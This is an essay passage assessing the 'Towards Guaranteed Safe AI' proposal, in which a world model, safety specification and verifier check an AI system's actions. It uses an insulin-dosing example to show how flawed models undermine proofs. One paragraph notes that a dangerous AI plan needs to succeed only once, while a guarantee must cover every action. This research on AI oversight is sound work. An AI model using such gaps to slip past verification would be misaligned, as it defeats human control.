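An explicit model could help people oversee an AI system's actions as well as its claims. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a family of approaches with three parts, in which the AI itself can remain a black box. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI's actions meet the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that they won't.

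Suppose an AI system doses insulin for a patient whose glucose is 200 milligrams per decilitre, and the specification says that glucose must not fall below 70. In a crude world model, each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40, so the verifier can prove that any dose up to 3.25 units is safe. But if a unit actually lowers this patient's glucose by 60, a dose of 3.25 units would take it down to 5, which would be fatal. The proof is valid, but it relies on a model that underestimates insulin's effect on this patient.

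Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their approach depends on the world model, and they rank ways of getting one by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1 of 5. Level 3 is a causal model, or a set of them, that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to answer some questions, such as whether a molecule is toxic, which also depends on facts about human cells.

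One proposal is for LLMs to write world models as programs, which would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Writing such a program is the same activity as writing a scientific model and has the same difficulties. The proposal lists predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges. EurekaBench suggests that an audit would find many errors, since the best agents of late 2026 still wrote mechanisms that broke basic constraints in the fields they were modelling.

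Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. The most practical is to build uncertainty into the model. If the verifier has to allow for any response between 30 and 60 per unit of insulin, it will approve at most about 2.2 units. That dose is safe for everyone in the range, but a patient at the lower end will still have a glucose level of about 135. They recommend the same approach for human behaviour, which nobody can predict precisely. The model lists everything a person might do, and the verifier checks every case.

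They also show how a known error rate carries through to the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is really safe over $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

An insulin system that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the guarantee is about 75 per cent after a day and 13 per cent after a week. A 99 per cent guarantee for a week would require an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 200,000. Somebody would need evidence for that value, so the reply doesn't remove the need to validate the model.

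Another, less convincing reply is that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The AI's own model could be accurate but in a form people can't audit. A dangerous plan also has to work only once, by a route the AI chooses, while a safety guarantee has to cover every relevant effect of every permitted action.

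Their final reply is that any method for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and an explicit drug equation has the same advantage over a network that predicts concentrations. But the argument only supports stating assumptions, which is less than the word "guaranteed" implies.

The general version of the proposal still appears to be at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents world models that are both learned and open to formal analysis as a vision for the next generation of agents, and cites progress on components such as learned models whose simplification error researchers can measure. Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (October 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe,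 because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates. Yu also asks which measurements would connect a model's behaviour in tests to safety in operation.

Narrow world models and safety specifications are much further along than general ones. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers have already built adequate world models by hand for some aircraft and self-driving car controllers, where the operating environment is known or can be controlled. They also say that designers of automated controllers routinely use safety specifications, such as a requirement that a robot not collide with anything.
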